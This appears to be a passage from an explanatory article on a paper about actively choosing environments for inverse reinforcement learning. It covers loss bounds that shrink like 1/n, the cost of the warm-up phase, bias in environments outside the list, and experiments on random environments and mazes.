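Suppose the list has 100 environments. In 99 of them the doors lead to A and B, and in the last they lead to A and C. After one pass through the list, the gain is 1/99 for each A–B environment and 1 for the A–C environment, so the learner spends the next 98 rounds in the A–C environment. After 1,000 rounds it has seen about 500 choices between A and C, while a learner that cycled through the list would have seen 10.

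### A loss that shrinks like 1/n

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in every environment on the list is at most on the order of

d⋆ d_U/(nm),

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the list can reveal, which is 2 in the example with three rooms. The effective dimension d⋆ is at least d_U/η, and equal to it when the dynamics are deterministic. The loss includes the entropy bonus. The number of environments doesn't appear, whereas the same analysis for a learner that only cycles gives d⋆ times the number of environments, divided by nm. The theorem therefore favors active selection when the list has more environments than reward directions. It requires the warm-up to take at most half of the rounds, and m to be at most ηd⋆H², because beyond that point extra demonstrations in one round no longer improve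 the bound.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) had already obtained the 1/n rate for a passive learner in one environment. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank like 1/√n. The estimate of θ still has an error on the order of 1/√n, but the loss grows with the square of this error, because small departures from an optimal policy add almost nothing to the loss. In the choice between two equally good rooms, an estimate that is off by 0.1 makes the learner choose one door 52.5% of the time, and the loss is 0.00125.

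For a reward with d features and deterministic dynamics, the squared error in the weights, measured by the curvature, is on the order of d/(ηn). The paper proves that no estimator can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, even one that is given approximate weights. With random dynamics, the upper bound can be larger, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can remove the difference. It also notes that behavior cloning achieves the same rate for a suitable policy class with d features. So within a single environment, IRL has an advantage mainly if the reward is simpler to describe than the policy.

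With deterministic dynamics, η = 1, d = d_U = 100 and a million demonstrations, the passive bound is about 0.0001 and the active bound is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The passive bound applies only to the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, while the active bound applies to the worst environment on the list.

### The warm-up and environments outside the list

The learner's estimate must be roughly right before it can judge which environments are informative. The warm-up therefore lasts until the accumulated information in the least explored direction passes a threshold that grows like H⁴. With η = 1, H = 10, d⋆ = 2, δ = 0.05 and features of length at most 1, the warm-up takes about 45 million demonstrations if each one adds 1 to the information in that direction.

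The guaranteed length of the warm-up is proportional to the number of environments and inversely proportional to the information from one full pass. In the list of 100 environments, only one demonstration per pass shows room C, so the warm-up takes about 50 times as long as it would if the learner divided its demonstrations evenly between the two kinds of environment. The theorem guarantees an improvement over cycling only after the warm-up, and the learner can't calculate when to end it because the threshold depends on the unknown weights.

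For environments outside the list, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. If a new environment has a door to a room D that no environment on the list contains, the learner may assign D any value within the assumed limits. Only a better list can remove this bias. The full statement in the appendix also multiplies the whole bound by a factor that can grow exponentially with H². For H = 10, η = 1, weights and features of length at most 1 and an entirely new reward direction, this factor exceeds 10⁹⁰. The bound is therefore informative only if the new environment depends almost entirely on reward directions that the list already covers.

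### Ten random environments and a hundred mazes

In the experiments, the learner received one demonstration per round for up to 100 rounds, and the warm-up took a third of the rounds. One test used lists of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten revealed the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well. The table shows the results for two more varied lists. In the first, rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of environments, and in the second, some pairs were much more alike than others. Each number is the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

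| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavior cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active selection helped most on the unevenly diverse list, where it reduced the loss by about a third compared with cycling. On the uniformly diverse list, the learner chose environments almost evenly, so the two methods performed similarly. The theorem doesn't explain the advantage, because its bound for active selection is no better than its bound for cycling when there are more unknown weights than environments. If each combination of state and action has its own weight, there are 100 unknown weights and only ten environments on the list.

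The second test used 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. The claim that active selection needs "up to five times fewer" demonstrations seems to come from this test. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The theorems don't cover the version without a warm-up, and a warm-up of 33 rounds is too short to visit all 100 mazes. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may work from the start because it naturally picks environments that reveal directions not yet covered.

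The active learner often chose mazes in which the robot couldn't reach any goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.
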